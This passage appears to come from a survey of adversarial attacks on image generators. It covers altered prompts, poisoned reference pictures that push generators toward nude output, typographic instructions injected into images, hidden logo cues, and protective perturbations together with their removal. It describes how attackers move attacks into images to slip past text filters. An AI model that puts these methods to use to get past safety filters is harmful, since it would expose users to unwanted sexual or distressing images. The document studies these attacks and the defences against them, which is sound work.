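The high success rates and the harmless hand-made errors are compatible because they answer different questions. Worst-case robustness concerns the most damaging change within a given limit. Probabilistic robustness, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues also describe, concerns the proportion of changes within the limit that do damage. For a prompt x, it can be written as

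robustness(x) = probability that the pictures from x′ still match those from x

where x′ is a random change within the limit. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, developed a way to estimate this for image generators with statistical guarantees. Their reason was that once somebody has found one adversarial prompt, a worst-case test can't show how robust the model is in general.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible misspellings and five of them spoil the picture. The model fails the worst-case test, but its probabilistic robustness is 99.5%. Someone who makes a random typing error has a 1 in 200 chance of a bad picture. An attacker who can test every misspelling is certain to find one that works. An attacker who gets only 50 random tries has about a 22% chance of finding one.

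The right measure depends on who chooses the change. For ordinary typing errors, the probabilistic measure is right, provided the experimenter samples errors in roughly the proportions people make them. People often hit a neighboring key, for example, so a test that inserts random letters could give the wrong result. The 70% to 86% that Gao and colleagues reported is close to a worst-case figure and probably far above the rate at which real typos spoil pictures.

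### Newer models and rewritten prompts

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 and 2023. An attack designed on one model threatens other services only if it also works on them. Du, Li and colleagues tried some of their prompts on Midjourney and DALL·E 2 and also got wrong pictures, but they published examples rather than a success rate. Gao and colleagues did much the same with DALL·E 2.

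*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of attacks on recent systems by how often they succeed, how well they transfer between models and how stealthy they are. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models. The benchmark includes 1,439 altered prompts that produce a wrong or targeted picture on a wide range of systems, and another 173 that produce toxic pictures.

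So newer models still have the problem. But 60% is the rate for the strongest attacks, and the researchers compiled the 1,439 prompts as a set of strong ones, so a typical altered prompt would probably do worse. Some prompts may also transfer just because their wording suggests the result. A request for a bat and a ball, for example, should produce a baseball bat on almost any model. An attack that exploits a quirk of one text encoder is less likely to work on other models.

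*MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with both text and pictures, reports attack success on surrogate models separately from robust accuracy. A surrogate is a model that the attacker can inspect and use to design the prompts. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked prompts that a model still handles correctly. A single figure for both would be misleading, because prompts designed on an open model may succeed often there but much less often on the service the attacker is targeting.

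Neither measure shows how much of the failure the attack caused. *Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li et al., 2026) tested 38 current models on 1,080 difficult prompts without attacking them, and checked the images with about 13,500 yes-or-no questions. The models still had trouble with scenes that combine many elements, and all of them struggled to draw things that a prompt only implied. If a complicated prompt fails 40% of the time as written and 60% after an attack, the attack is responsible for 20 percentage points. If a simple prompt that almost never fails as written also fails 60% of the time after an attack, the attack is responsible for nearly all 60.

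The experiments on Stable Diffusion left out the rewriting step that many services apply to prompts. Whether rewriting would correct an altered prompt probably depends on the type of change. "A rde ball" has only one sensible reading, and a good language model would almost certainly correct it. The same goes for most look-alike letters. The effect of rewriting on a meaningless suffix is harder to predict, because the language model might drop the stray words or work them into the scene.

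When an attack uses natural wording, the language model that rewrites the prompt has no errors to correct. It cannot detect that somebody else added the ball to "a bat and a ball", and it may well strengthen the attack by describing a baseball field. The natural-sounding prompts of Liu and colleagues would probably still work for the same reason, although the rewriting could weaken them by surrounding the important words with new detail. Results from 2023 for spelling changes are therefore poor evidence about current services, while those for misleading but fluent wording may still hold.

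### How an altered prompt could reach a user

In an experiment, the researcher submits the altered prompt, but a real attacker needs a way to add the suffix to another user's prompt, such as "a red ball". This is most plausible when users willingly take their wording from someone else.

Users might copy a prompt that a stranger has published. Pasting it preserves any look-alike letters, which retyping would remove. Shared prompts also tend to be full of artists' names and terms such as "highly detailed", so an extra odd word may go unnoticed. People often reuse such a prompt with a different subject, so a hidden addition would affect many pictures.

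However, people usually copy a prompt because they liked the sample picture. If their own picture shows the wrong object, they will discard the prompt. An attacker therefore has few reasons to target people who copy prompts, except to introduce a slant they wouldn't notice, such as a preference for one brand.

A prompt-improving service is in a better position to alter prompts because its customers expect it to change their text. Kou and colleagues showed how such a service could slant the result. Their program first adds the usual descriptive words to the user's prompt. It then generates guide pictures from a version that openly names the target, with "Android" in place of "phone". Next it restores the user's word and adjusts the added description until the model's output moves toward the guide pictures. The program penalizes words closely related to the target. Without this penalty, it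 tended to choose revealing ones, such as "Army" when the aim was to draw more men.

The experiment used 50 prompts for each of four subjects (people, food, phones and rooms), with ten pictures made from each prompt. CLIP scored how well the pictures matched the target. With the iPhone as the target, the average score was 22.4 for the original prompts, 23.5 after ordinary improvement and 24.7 after slanted improvement. On a later version of Stable Diffusion, which the program had not used to design the prompts, the scores were 22.8, 23.9 and 25.2. A separate model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture gave the phone pictures slightly higher scores after slanted improvement than after ordinary improvement.

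The size of the slant is hard to judge from these scores. Ordinary prompt improvement raised the iPhone and Android scores by the same amount, about 1.2 points, so the scores must partly reflect how clearly a picture shows any phone. The researchers also counted how many pictures looked more like one alternative than the other, which is a better test. By that measure, the slanted prompts moved the pictures toward the target in most cases, but sometimes the users' original prompts were already more biased.

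A program, not people, tested whether users would notice the attack. It checked how closely any single word in the prompt was related to the target, and the slanted prompts mostly scored no worse than ordinary improved ones. But the published examples contain nonsense words and mangled artists' names, and one changes the user's own word "holding" to "folding". Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the garbled text could make users suspicious. They tried adding a penalty for clumsy language, but the attack then worked less well.

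A service that wanted to steer images toward one brand today might not need the paper's method. It could instruct a language model to improve each prompt in fluent English while favoring details typical of that brand. If a hosted generator rewrites prompts without showing them to the customer, the new wording wouldn't even need to sound natural. The danger comes mainly from the customer's trust in whoever rewrites the prompt, so making an image model more resistant to strange words would do little to reduce it.

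### What the user would see at once

The table gives a rough judgement for a user who knows what they asked for, reads the prompt and looks at the picture.

| Change | Visible in the prompt? | Visible in the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing or sound-alike error | Yes, on rereading | Yes, if an object or color is wrong |
| Look-alike letter from another script | Hardly ever | Often, but the user may blame the model's habits |
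| Extra or replaced noun | Yes | Yes. The object is missing, merged or replaced. |
| Suffix that swaps an object | Yes | Yes |
| Natural-sounding targeted prompt | Only if the user remembers their own wording | Yes |
| Slanted improvement | Sometimes, as garbled words | Not in a single picture |

Most of these attacks produce an obviously wrong picture because of how the researchers defined success. Du, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a classifier no longer recognised the requested object, and Gao and colleagues when people rated the match as clearly worse. A high success rate by either definition means many pictures have faults a user could see. The objection that users would notice these faults is therefore strongest against the attacks with some of the highest published rates, at least when somebody checks the picture.

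Looking at the pictures is a much weaker defense against a slant. Suppose an ordinary prompt shows each of two phone brands half the time, and a service raises one brand's share to 70%. A user who makes four pictures and sees that brand in three of them has no reason to suspect anything, because it would appear in at least three out of four 31% of the time without any interference. To detect the slant, someone would have to generate hundreds of pictures from both the original and altered prompts and count how often each brand appears.

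## Experiments in which an outsider supplies a harmful input picture

People often use pictures from strangers. For example, a user who wants a portrait in the style of a famous painting may download a copy of the painting and give it to the generator as a reference. If someone has altered that copy, the result may be sexual or violent even though the prompt is harmless and the painting looks normal. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that such pictures can work very well, but they have much less evidence that users would ever come across one.

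### How the attack changes a picture

A generator that accepts reference pictures uses an image encoder to turn each one into an embedding. Many open systems use IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds the embedding into a model such as Stable Diffusion alongside the prompt. The later stages work from the embedding, so an attacker who controls it also controls most of what the reference contributes.

The attacker starts with a harmless picture, such as a landscape painting, and chooses a target, such as a sexual photograph. They then look for an altered picture x′ that solves

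minimise dist(f(x′), f(t)), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the harmless picture, t is the target, f is the encoder, and dist is the distance between two embeddings. The index i runs over every color value of every pixel, and ε is the pixel budget, the most that any of these values may change. If ε is small, a person looking at x′ still sees the landscape. But its embedding is close to that of the sexual photograph, so the generator produces roughly what it would have produced from the photograph.

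A search for an input picture can follow the gradient directly, unlike a search among words. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder but not the rest of the generator, and most open systems use versions of CLIP as the encoder that anyone can download. Owners of photographs can use the same weakness to protect them. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a way to alter a photograph so that commercial editing tools misclassify it as unsafe and refuse to edit it.

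### The hijacking study

In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) call their version the hijacking attack, because unsuspecting users carry it out. An attacker who wants to discredit an image service puts altered pictures online. A user downloads one, uses it as a reference and gets a sexual picture, then blames the operator because nothing in the prompt or the reference seems to explain the result. Chen and colleagues argue that altered prompts would work badly for this purpose, because most published examples contain gibberish or openly sexual words that an ordinary user wouldn't copy.

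The experiments covered twelve combinations of generator, encoder and adapter on three tasks. The generators were Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL, and Kolors, which is also available as a paid web service.

The first task combined a reference painting with a text prompt. The researchers altered 20 paintings and made 1,000 pictures with each of five combinations. Users can set how strongly the reference influences the result, and this setting made a large difference. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which software detected exposed body parts among the five combinations.

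| Influence of the reference | Nudity with unaltered paintings | Nudity with altered paintings |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.3–1.4% | 2.2–20.5% |
| One half | 0.2–0.6% | 22.4–76.0% |
| Three quarters | 0.1–0.9% | 57.3–83.1% |
| Full | 0.0–2.0% | 54.1–81.4% |

A broader safety checker flagged 77% to 96% of the pictures at full influence. The nudity detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless pictures, so its errors can't explain the gap between altered and unaltered paintings. But the 1,000 pictures came from only 20 paintings, so they are not independent tests. All 20 paintings were altered to resemble the same sexual picture, and another target might give different results.

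In the second task, the user replaces the face in a portrait with one from the web. The attacker's target was a gruesome, skull-like face. For the three combinations that relied on CLIP alone, the attack raised the score for similarity to that face from 0.05–0.07 to 0.29–0.61. The attack was less reliable against the other three, which also used a face recognition model, because the attacker had to choose which of the two encoders to target, and the better choice varied.

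The third task was virtual try-on, in which a shopper sees a garment on a photograph of a person. Altered garment pictures led to nudity in 56.2% of results, compared with 0.2% for unaltered ones. This may be the most harmful of the three cases because the person shown undressed could be the shopper.

The attack is less effective when the change to the picture is less visible. When Chen and colleagues halved the pixel budget, the nudity rate for paintings at full influence fell to between 29.5% and 58.6%. With a quarter of the original budget, it fell to between 5.6% and 25.0%.

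### When the attacker does not know the encoder

These rates apply when the attacker has the same encoder as the service. The largest commercial services don't publish their encoders, so the results for a mismatched encoder are more relevant to them.

Chen and colleagues used one encoder to design altered paintings, then tried the paintings on two generators that used different encoders. Nudity appeared in less than 4% of the pictures. A known technique for making attacks transfer between models raised the highest rate to 36.4%. Both tests allowed twice the usual pixel budget, which the researchers concede may make the change noticeable.

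The paper concludes that a private encoder isn't reliable protection. This is fair, but a private encoder should still help considerably, because the attacker would have to accept both a lower success rate and a more visible change.

### What the operator can do

An altered reference picture works because its embedding is close to that of a sexual picture, and the operator can check for this closeness before generating anything. Chen and colleagues found that altered paintings' embeddings were more similar to the embedding of the word "nudity" than unaltered paintings' were, so a filter could reject references whose similarity exceeds some threshold.

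They object that a filter still leaves the user without the picture they asked for, and that blocking the result reveals it was offensive, which is enough to damage the operator's reputation. The second argument seems weak. The web version of Kolors, for example, reports "Process failed" when it blocks a picture, and many users would take that for a technical fault. A bigger problem is that filters miss some offensive pictures. One altered picture got a nude past the Kolors filter about 60% of the time.

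Concept erasing, which trains or steers a generator away from a subject such as nudity, reduced the number of sexual pictures. But it didn't restore the style or content of the harmless reference, because the misleading embedding was still there.

As a defense, Chen and colleagues favor replacing CLIP with a version trained on adversarial pictures. This version's embeddings change less when somebody alters the pixels. The highest nudity rate fell from 82.2% to 9.3% in one painting test, from 58.8% to 4.3% in another, and from 56.2% to 1.2% in the try-on test. Users also got results closer to what they had asked for.

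However, the new encoder made the face replacement worse for everyone. The similarity between an unaltered face and the face in the finished picture fell from 0.41 to 0.29 in one model and from 0.35 to 0.19 in another. The encoder would be worthwhile only for an operator who expected many attacks.

### From an altered file to a public complaint

For the hijacking attack to work, users must also find the altered file, choose it and complain about the result. Chen and colleagues regard these steps as largely outside their technical work but discuss whether each is feasible.

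| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The altered picture produces offensive results | Laboratory tests on twelve combinations, plus examples from an online try-on demo and the Kolors web service |
| Users don't notice the alteration | A small pixel budget and sample pictures, but no test with viewers |
| The alteration survives copying | Laboratory tests with lossless files, and successful uploads to the two online services |
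| Users find and choose the altered copy | Argument only: anyone can upload pictures, and an attacker could buy search advertising |
| Users blame the operator | An analogy with complaints about Google in 2024 |

Websites often compress uploaded pictures, which may remove a faint alteration. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that heavy compression could defeat their attack, but they cite earlier work on alterations that survive it. They also admit their method can leave visible noise in flat areas such as a clear sky.

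The fourth step is the least certain because a famous painting has many copies online, and most users will pick a clean one. Buying advertisements would bring more people to the altered copy, but it leaves a record of who paid.

For the last step, Chen and colleagues cite Google's decision in February 2024 to stop its image generator from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. This case shows that public complaints can force an operator to act, but it involved no attacker, and the fault lay in the model itself. A complaint about a hijacked picture depends on one particular file. A journalist who tried another copy of the painting would get a normal result, and an operator who compared the two copies could show that somebody had tampered with one.

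The attacker could more easily give the service an openly sexual reference, publish the result and falsely claim that the request was innocent. The hijacking attack has the advantage that its witnesses would be telling the truth, but the attacker would need many of them to justify the extra work.

### Editing apps with fixed prompts

Some editing apps let the user supply only a picture. The user presses a button such as "make my clothes black", and the app adds a prompt that its developer wrote. An attacker can't change this prompt, so a developer might assume the app is safe.

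Wang, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, tested this assumption on four models that fill in part of a picture. Their method compares the finished result with the target, instead of comparing embeddings:

minimise ‖(G(x′, p) − t) ⊙ m‖²

G(x′, p) is the picture the generator makes from the altered input x′ and the fixed prompt p, t is the target, and m is a mask that marks the area to change. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so differences outside the marked area don't count. The attacker can therefore choose what appears and where, but needs full access to the generator, not just its encoder.

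Wang and colleagues used 50 source pictures and two automatic detectors. Success rates, averaged over the two detectors, ranged from 37% to 64% for attacks aimed at sexual content and from 55% to 63% for those aimed at disturbing content. These averages are only rough estimates because the detectors often gave different results. For sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one flagged 80% of the results and the other flagged 48%.

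An altered picture worked almost as well with prompts the attacker hadn't planned for, with average success rates of 57% to 62% for sexual content. This makes the attack more practical, since an outsider may not know an app's exact prompt. Altered pictures worked less reliably on other models, with success rates for sexual content ranging from 11% to 61%, depending on the model used to alter the picture and the model attacked. Wang and colleagues list poor transfer between models as a limit on real-world use. They tested models that anyone can download, not a working app.

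Their formula also has no pixel budget to keep the changes small, though they describe the changes as imperceptible. Compared with the hijacking study, this study is therefore weaker evidence that a stranger would accept the altered picture. It applies better to cases where the attacker is the app's own user and doesn't need to fool anyone.

The same is true of the picture-only attack that Zeng, Cao and colleagues had published a year earlier in *AdvI2I* (2024). Their attacker is a user who wants forbidden content and finds that text filters catch adversarial prompts. In their tests, a filter based on a language model cut the success rate of five kinds of prompt attack to 20% or less. They moved the attack into the picture because those filters read only text. According to Chen and colleagues, the pixel budget in *AdvI2I* was at least eight times as large as their own.

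### Words and faint shapes inside the picture

An attacker may not need to calculate anything to change a model's output. In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed words on 1,000 photographs of faces and asked four models to turn each one into an old film photograph. When the word was "hat", the models tended to add a hat.

The researchers used CLIP to score how well each new picture matched the printed word. A clearly visible "hat" raised the average score by 5.3 points, and "naked" raised it by 2.8. When the words were almost the same color as the border around the photograph, the gains shrank to 1.0 and 0.6. These scores don't show how many pictures changed. They may also be too high, because CLIP responds to lettering and could score a picture higher if the printed word remained in it.

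Few people would innocently choose a reference portrait with "naked" printed across it, so an outsider would need faint words, which had much less effect, or words that seem to belong, such as a slogan on a T-shirt. A user who wants a forbidden picture can print the word openly on the reference image instead of typing it in the prompt. All five prompt filters in the study passed the prompt text, which was harmless on its own.

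In a follow-up, *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues printed whole instructions on the pictures. They published examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina following the instructions, but found that Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted them. Telling the open models to ignore any text in the picture made little difference. The tests date from early 2025 or before, so newer systems may behave differently.

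More recently, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) hid a faint logo or other simple pattern in a picture and asked a commercial image editor to make a related change (*Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*). If they asked it to add a car to a picture containing a faint Mercedes-Benz logo, the new car might carry the logo.

At a moderate strength, 30 volunteers missed the hidden patterns 70% to 88% of the time, depending on the pattern. When given the pictures whose patterns the volunteers missed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the pattern 46.7 percentage points more often than it did without the hidden cue. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was less susceptible, with an increase of about 21 points across all the pictures. The attacker needed no knowledge of either editor, so these results are better evidence about commercial services than the tests on open models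 are.

The conditions favored the attack, though. In a trial with a fainter logo, Gemini drew the logo in 45% of edits that added a car but only 3% of those that added a laptop. On textured backgrounds, the rate for cars fell to 1%. The researchers also placed the patterns themselves. They note that a real attacker would have to alter every picture the victim later edits, for example by running an image service, and they propose a poisoned model to avoid this. As with the slanted phone pictures, the user would probably not object to the result.

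### When seeing the picture is the harm

A user who expects a landscape and gets a nude will notice, but only after seeing it. The objection that an attack does little harm if the user notices the wrong image is therefore convincing when a dog replaces a cat, but not when the picture is distressing to look at.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which introduced a method for suppressing unsafe pictures, defines inappropriate content by its effect on the viewer, as material that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Under this definition, the harm occurs as soon as the user sees the picture, so only a filter that acts before then can prevent it.

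Retrying may add to the harm, because the altered reference is still part of the request. If each generated picture has a 70% chance of containing nudity and the tries are independent, a user who tries three more times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one more nude. To avoid this, the user has to change the reference, which they have no obvious reason to suspect.

How much this matters depends on the picture and the person. Many adults would not mind seeing a painted nude. It would be worse if a teacher were showing the screen to a class, or if a shopper saw their own body undressed. Making another picture doesn't undo either experience or withdraw a complaint the user has already posted, although one complaint about one file is unlikely to hurt a large operator much.

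People can also get unexpected harmful pictures without any attack. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) reports that harmless requests for pictures in the style of social media sites produced results reminiscent of pornography and self-harm, and recommends warning users. If 1 in 10,000 reference pictures is altered and 70% of those produce a sexual result, the attack would expose about 70 people in a million requests. An ordinary failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would expose about 100.

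## Experiments in which owners perturb their own pictures as protection

An artist, or someone who appears in a photograph, can add faint noise to the picture before posting it, to spoil the results for anyone who later tries to copy or edit it with an image generator. This protective perturbation is the same kind of noise that can be used in a downloaded painting to attack a generator's user. Researchers reported very good results with this method in 2023, but later tests showed ways around most of the protections.

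### Style, faces and edits

Someone who wants new pictures in a living artist's style can fine-tune a generator, or train an existing model a little further, on the artist's work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that as few as 20 pieces are enough and that the training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Their free tool, also called Glaze, changes each artwork so that a model trained on it learns a different style.

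*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person. DreamBooth is a popular way to fine-tune a generator on a few photographs of someone so that it can draw them in new scenes. Anti-DreamBooth changes the photographs so that a model fine-tuned on them draws the person badly.

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) deals with edits that need no training. One example turns a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. The paper's tool, PhotoGuard, changes a photograph so that such edits look unrealistic.

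Like the hijacking attack on reference pictures, Glaze and the simpler version of PhotoGuard move a picture's embedding toward that of a target picture. PhotoGuard's target can be a plain gray picture, in which case the generator starts its edit from something close to a gray rectangle. Glaze's target is a copy of the artwork that software has redrawn in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. Since both versions show the same subject, the perturbation mainly affects the style.

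With the simpler version of PhotoGuard, the generator still followed the prompt and put the two men in wedding suits, though the men had visible flaws. A stronger version runs the generator and pushes the finished picture toward gray, which removed the suits. This version needs far more memory, so Salman and colleagues calculated the effect of only a few drawing steps.

Anti-DreamBooth has a harder problem because the model it has to disrupt doesn't exist yet. The imitator will create it by training on the perturbed photographs. The aim is to

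maximise error(M(x + δ), x), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

where x stands for the original photographs, δ for the perturbations and ε for the limit on how visible they may be. M(x + δ) is the model trained on the perturbed photographs, and the error measures how badly it reconstructs the originals. The program approximates this by taking turns. It trains a stand-in model, adjusts the perturbations to increase that model's error, and trains again on the new versions.

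### The results from 2023

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists and showed participants real works by an artist next to imitations made with Stable Diffusion. Participants rated the protection successful less than 5% of the time without Glaze and more than 93% of the time with it. The rate was still 87% when the artist had protected only a quarter of their work, and above 85% after the researchers tried several ways of removing the perturbation. More than 92% of the artists were willing to post work with the standard perturbation, and about a third would have accepted a clearly visible one.

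Le and colleagues trained models on four photographs per person, for 50 people from each of two collections. The table shows the results for one collection when some of the four photographs were unprotected. Software measured how similar the generated faces were to the real face, and a higher score means a closer match.

| Protected photographs | Unprotected photographs | Results with no detectable face | Similarity to the real face |
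|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

Protection therefore did almost nothing when three of the four photographs were clean, which is a problem for anyone who already has years of pictures online. It also worked less well in the other collection, where protecting all four photographs raised the share of results without a face only from 10% to 31%. A more encouraging study had 40 participants, who judged an average of 4.72 out of six pictures per person to be good quality without protection and 0.42 with it.

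Blurring or compressing the protected photographs reduced the 63% in the table, in some cases to 7%, the same as with no protection. Le and colleagues call this a slight weakening because picture quality stayed poor by a general measure. This seems too generous, since a harasser needs a recognisable face and may not care about some grain.

Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of unprotected ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.58 for the simpler version of PhotoGuard and 0.50 for the stronger one. Random noise of the same strength scored 0.75. The scores show that protection changed the edits, but not whether viewers would find them unconvincing. Two months later, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that ordinary file compression undid much of the effect.

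### When the imitator tries to get around it

The best-known challenge came from Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tried to copy artists' styles from pictures protected with Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another tool against style copying.

The researchers chose five historical and five contemporary artists, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected works by each, and made pictures from ten prompts. For every prompt, five paid online raters compared a picture from this model with one from a model trained on unprotected work. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected work. A rate of 50% means protection made no difference, while a rate near zero means it worked very well.

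Imitations of Glaze-protected work scored 30% even when no one tried to defeat the protection. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply a score of at most 10%. They attribute the gap mainly to their training program, a common one that differed slightly from the program used to test Glaze. Artists can't control which training program an imitator uses.

Hönig and colleagues then tried four ways of weakening the perturbation, three of which only processed the pictures before training. The most effective combined ordinary image tools and had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three protections. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so it didn't depend on the model's earlier training on a famous style.

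An imitator can also try all four methods and keep the best picture. These best pictures beat single pictures made from unprotected work. Luck probably explains part of this, because the raters' votes seem to have both chosen and scored the best picture. If each method had a 40% chance of winning each of five independent raters' votes, the highest of the four scores would average about 62%. But real imitators also choose among their attempts, so the protection has to spoil all of them.

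The raters were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people are also potential buyers of art, which is reasonable if the harm is lost business. A bigger limitation is that a 50% score doesn't mean the imitation was good. For some artists, the model produced poor imitations even from unprotected work, and these artists appeared the best protected.

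### Comparing the tools

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COPYRIGHTMETER*, tested 17 ways of protecting copyright and found 16 of them vulnerable. Five of the 17 were perturbations that owners add to their pictures, and the rest were other techniques, such as watermarks. The researchers tested the perturbations against five methods of removal.

Mist gave the strongest protection. It raised a measure of the difference between the imitations and the originals from about 150 to 400. Glaze raised the same measure only from 206 to 212 on paintings. This result may understate Glaze's protection, because its code is not public and the researchers had to use another group's reconstruction. Glaze also did better when they switched to another training program, while PhotoGuard did worse. An artist therefore can't pick the best tool without knowing how the imitator will train the model.

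All the protections except Glaze became clearly weaker after removal, and Glaze had provided little protection before it. In a user study with the same kind of comparison as Hönig and colleagues used, imitations of Mist-protected work succeeded less than 10% of the time, rising to around 35% after one of the strongest removal methods. Xu and colleagues conclude that people could still tell the difference, while Hönig and colleagues conclude that the tools give artists a false sense of security. Their results are closer than these conclusions suggest, since both studies found that a single removal method usually left some protection in place.

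### Finding the perturbation

Artists need protection tools they can download, but anyone who wants to study those tools can download them too. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used public tools to make protected pictures and trained a model to recognise the perturbations. Their program flags a protected picture, estimates the perturbation and subtracts it.

The program detected 99.98% of pictures protected with NightShade, a related tool designed to corrupt a model's training, and did not flag any clean ones. These figures don't show how well it restores pictures protected with Glaze. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the method works because the perturbations are more regular than the pictures that contain them. A more random perturbation would be harder to learn, but Fast Company Middle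 East reported that it might also make the picture unrecognisable to people.

Detection could sometimes help the artist. A company that collects millions of pictures could use it to leave out the protected ones, which is what many of their owners want. But the company could also remove the perturbations and train on those pictures anyway.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes a simpler approach that uses general image models anyone can obtain. It doesn't need a collection of matched protected and clean pictures. If these models can remove a picture's protection, an imitator needs little expertise.

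### Protection against current editors

Older protections worked poorly against newer editing models even when nobody tried to remove them. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) tested FLUX.2, a recent family of editors, on photographs that had been shrunk, as often happens when people share them. The researchers scored how much the protection altered the finished edit. At the least favorable size, published protections scored at most 0.097. The best of them scored 0.166 to 0.192 after the researchers adapted it to withstand changes to the picture, and a new method designed for resizing scored 0.386 to 0.463. The new method did worst on the largest model.

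Other new methods also look promising. *VETO* (2026) reports one test in which edits of protected pictures succeeded 6% of the time on FLUX.2 and about 15% on another editor, FIBO Edit, compared with 23% and 29% under the best earlier protections. The method in *Copying As Defense* (2026) makes an editor copy the picture instead of changing it. The full process takes almost 11 minutes of computing per picture, but about three minutes was enough to protect pictures better than the older methods did. Glaze and PhotoGuard also did well in their first tests, so people who are trying hard to defeat the new protections need to repeat these tests.

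*MIRAGE* perturbs pictures to trigger the safety filters of commercial editors. This succeeded more than 88% of the time on several services, without access to their models. That is an important advance, because most earlier methods required a copy of the model. But the protection relies on a mistake by the filter, which the operator has good reason to fix. Someone who gets a refusal can also switch to an editor without a filter.

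### The disadvantage of going first

An owner has to choose a perturbation before knowing which model, training program or removal method an imitator will use, and the imitator can wait for better tools. Glaze's developers responded to Hönig and colleagues with a version meant to resist their methods, but it couldn't protect copies people had already saved.

If there is a one in five chance each year that somebody publishes a way to defeat a particular protection, the chance that it still works is 33% after five years and 11% after ten. A photograph of a child may need protection for more than ten years.

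*BlurGuard* (2025) points out that protection also fails if an unprotected copy becomes public, because an editor can use that one instead. Established artists usually have many unprotected copies online. In the Glaze survey, more than 40% of artists with work online expected their number of online pieces to grow by at least 25% within a year. Even if they protected all the new pieces, imitators could train on the old ones.

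Salman and colleagues proposed that companies developing image generators offer owners a protective perturbation and train their future models to respond to it, so that pictures perturbed earlier would stay protected. This could work for hosted services whose operators cooperate. It wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded, and an imitator could use a generator from a company that doesn't take part.

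### What the imitator notices

An imitator who gets a muddy portrait can try again like any other user, but has more reason to persist and can usually compare the result with the artist's real work. Distorted faces or strange textures may reveal that the original picture is protected, and the imitator can then look for a way to remove the perturbation.

A subtler perturbation would avoid this, but it might not help the artist. If Glaze changed the style so slightly that neither the imitator nor the customers noticed, the imitator could still sell the pictures as the artist's style, and the artist would lose the same business. To prevent that, the pictures have to be bad enough for somebody to reject them, and the imitator will probably see them first.

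When a company trains a model on millions of pictures, nobody there is likely to check how well the model imitates one particular artist, so a protective perturbation could go unnoticed for some time. The company can still search for perturbations automatically, as Foerster and colleagues did.

### Whether extra effort deters people

The developers of these tools never promised permanent protection. Salman and colleagues accept that people could already fake photographs by hand, but say that generators made it much easier, and they want to make it harder again. Shan and colleagues expected Glaze to fail eventually but hoped it would help artists until the law caught up.

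Protection that determined imitators can get around can still be useful if most imitators are casual. On scenario.gg, a web service that trains a model on pictures its customers upload, artists rated Glaze's protection as successful about 92% of the time. A customer who saw a bad result there might give up, though a more determined one could clean the pictures before uploading them. If 60 out of 100 imitators gave up, the protection would prevent a lot of harm even if the other 40 all succeeded.

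The benefit could disappear if one of those 40 shared the result. People already exchange fine-tuned models online, so one skilled imitator can do the work for everyone else. A free program that removes perturbations would have the same effect. Sharing matters less for a private photograph that only one harasser wants to edit, so deterrence may protect such a photograph better than it protects a popular artist's style.

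Protection can also do harm if owners trust it too much. In the Glaze survey, about half of the artists who posted work online had reduced or removed it because of AI, or expected to. If they keep posting because they trust Glaze and it then fails, imitators will have more to copy. But many of these artists need to show their work to find customers, so they may reasonably accept that risk.

The experiments don't show how many imitators give up, because the researchers knew about the protection and kept going. The LightShed project page lists 8.8 million downloads of Glaze and NightShade, but that figure reflects how many people wanted protection, not how many imitators it stopped. Researchers could test this better by asking ordinary people to imitate an artist or edit a photograph, giving some of them protected pictures without telling them, and recording who stops, who tries another service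 and who looks for a removal tool. They could also have artists protect a random half of their new work, then count the imitations of each half that appear on model-sharing sites over the next few years.

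## Human studies and usage logs: whether people notice and correct an unwanted picture

Researchers know only slightly more about ordinary users who get an unwanted picture than about imitators who get a spoiled one. The noticing objection assumes that ordinary users will catch the bad picture and replace it. To do that, they have to see that something is wrong, work out whether the prompt, the reference picture or the tool caused it, and get a better picture before anyone uses the bad one.

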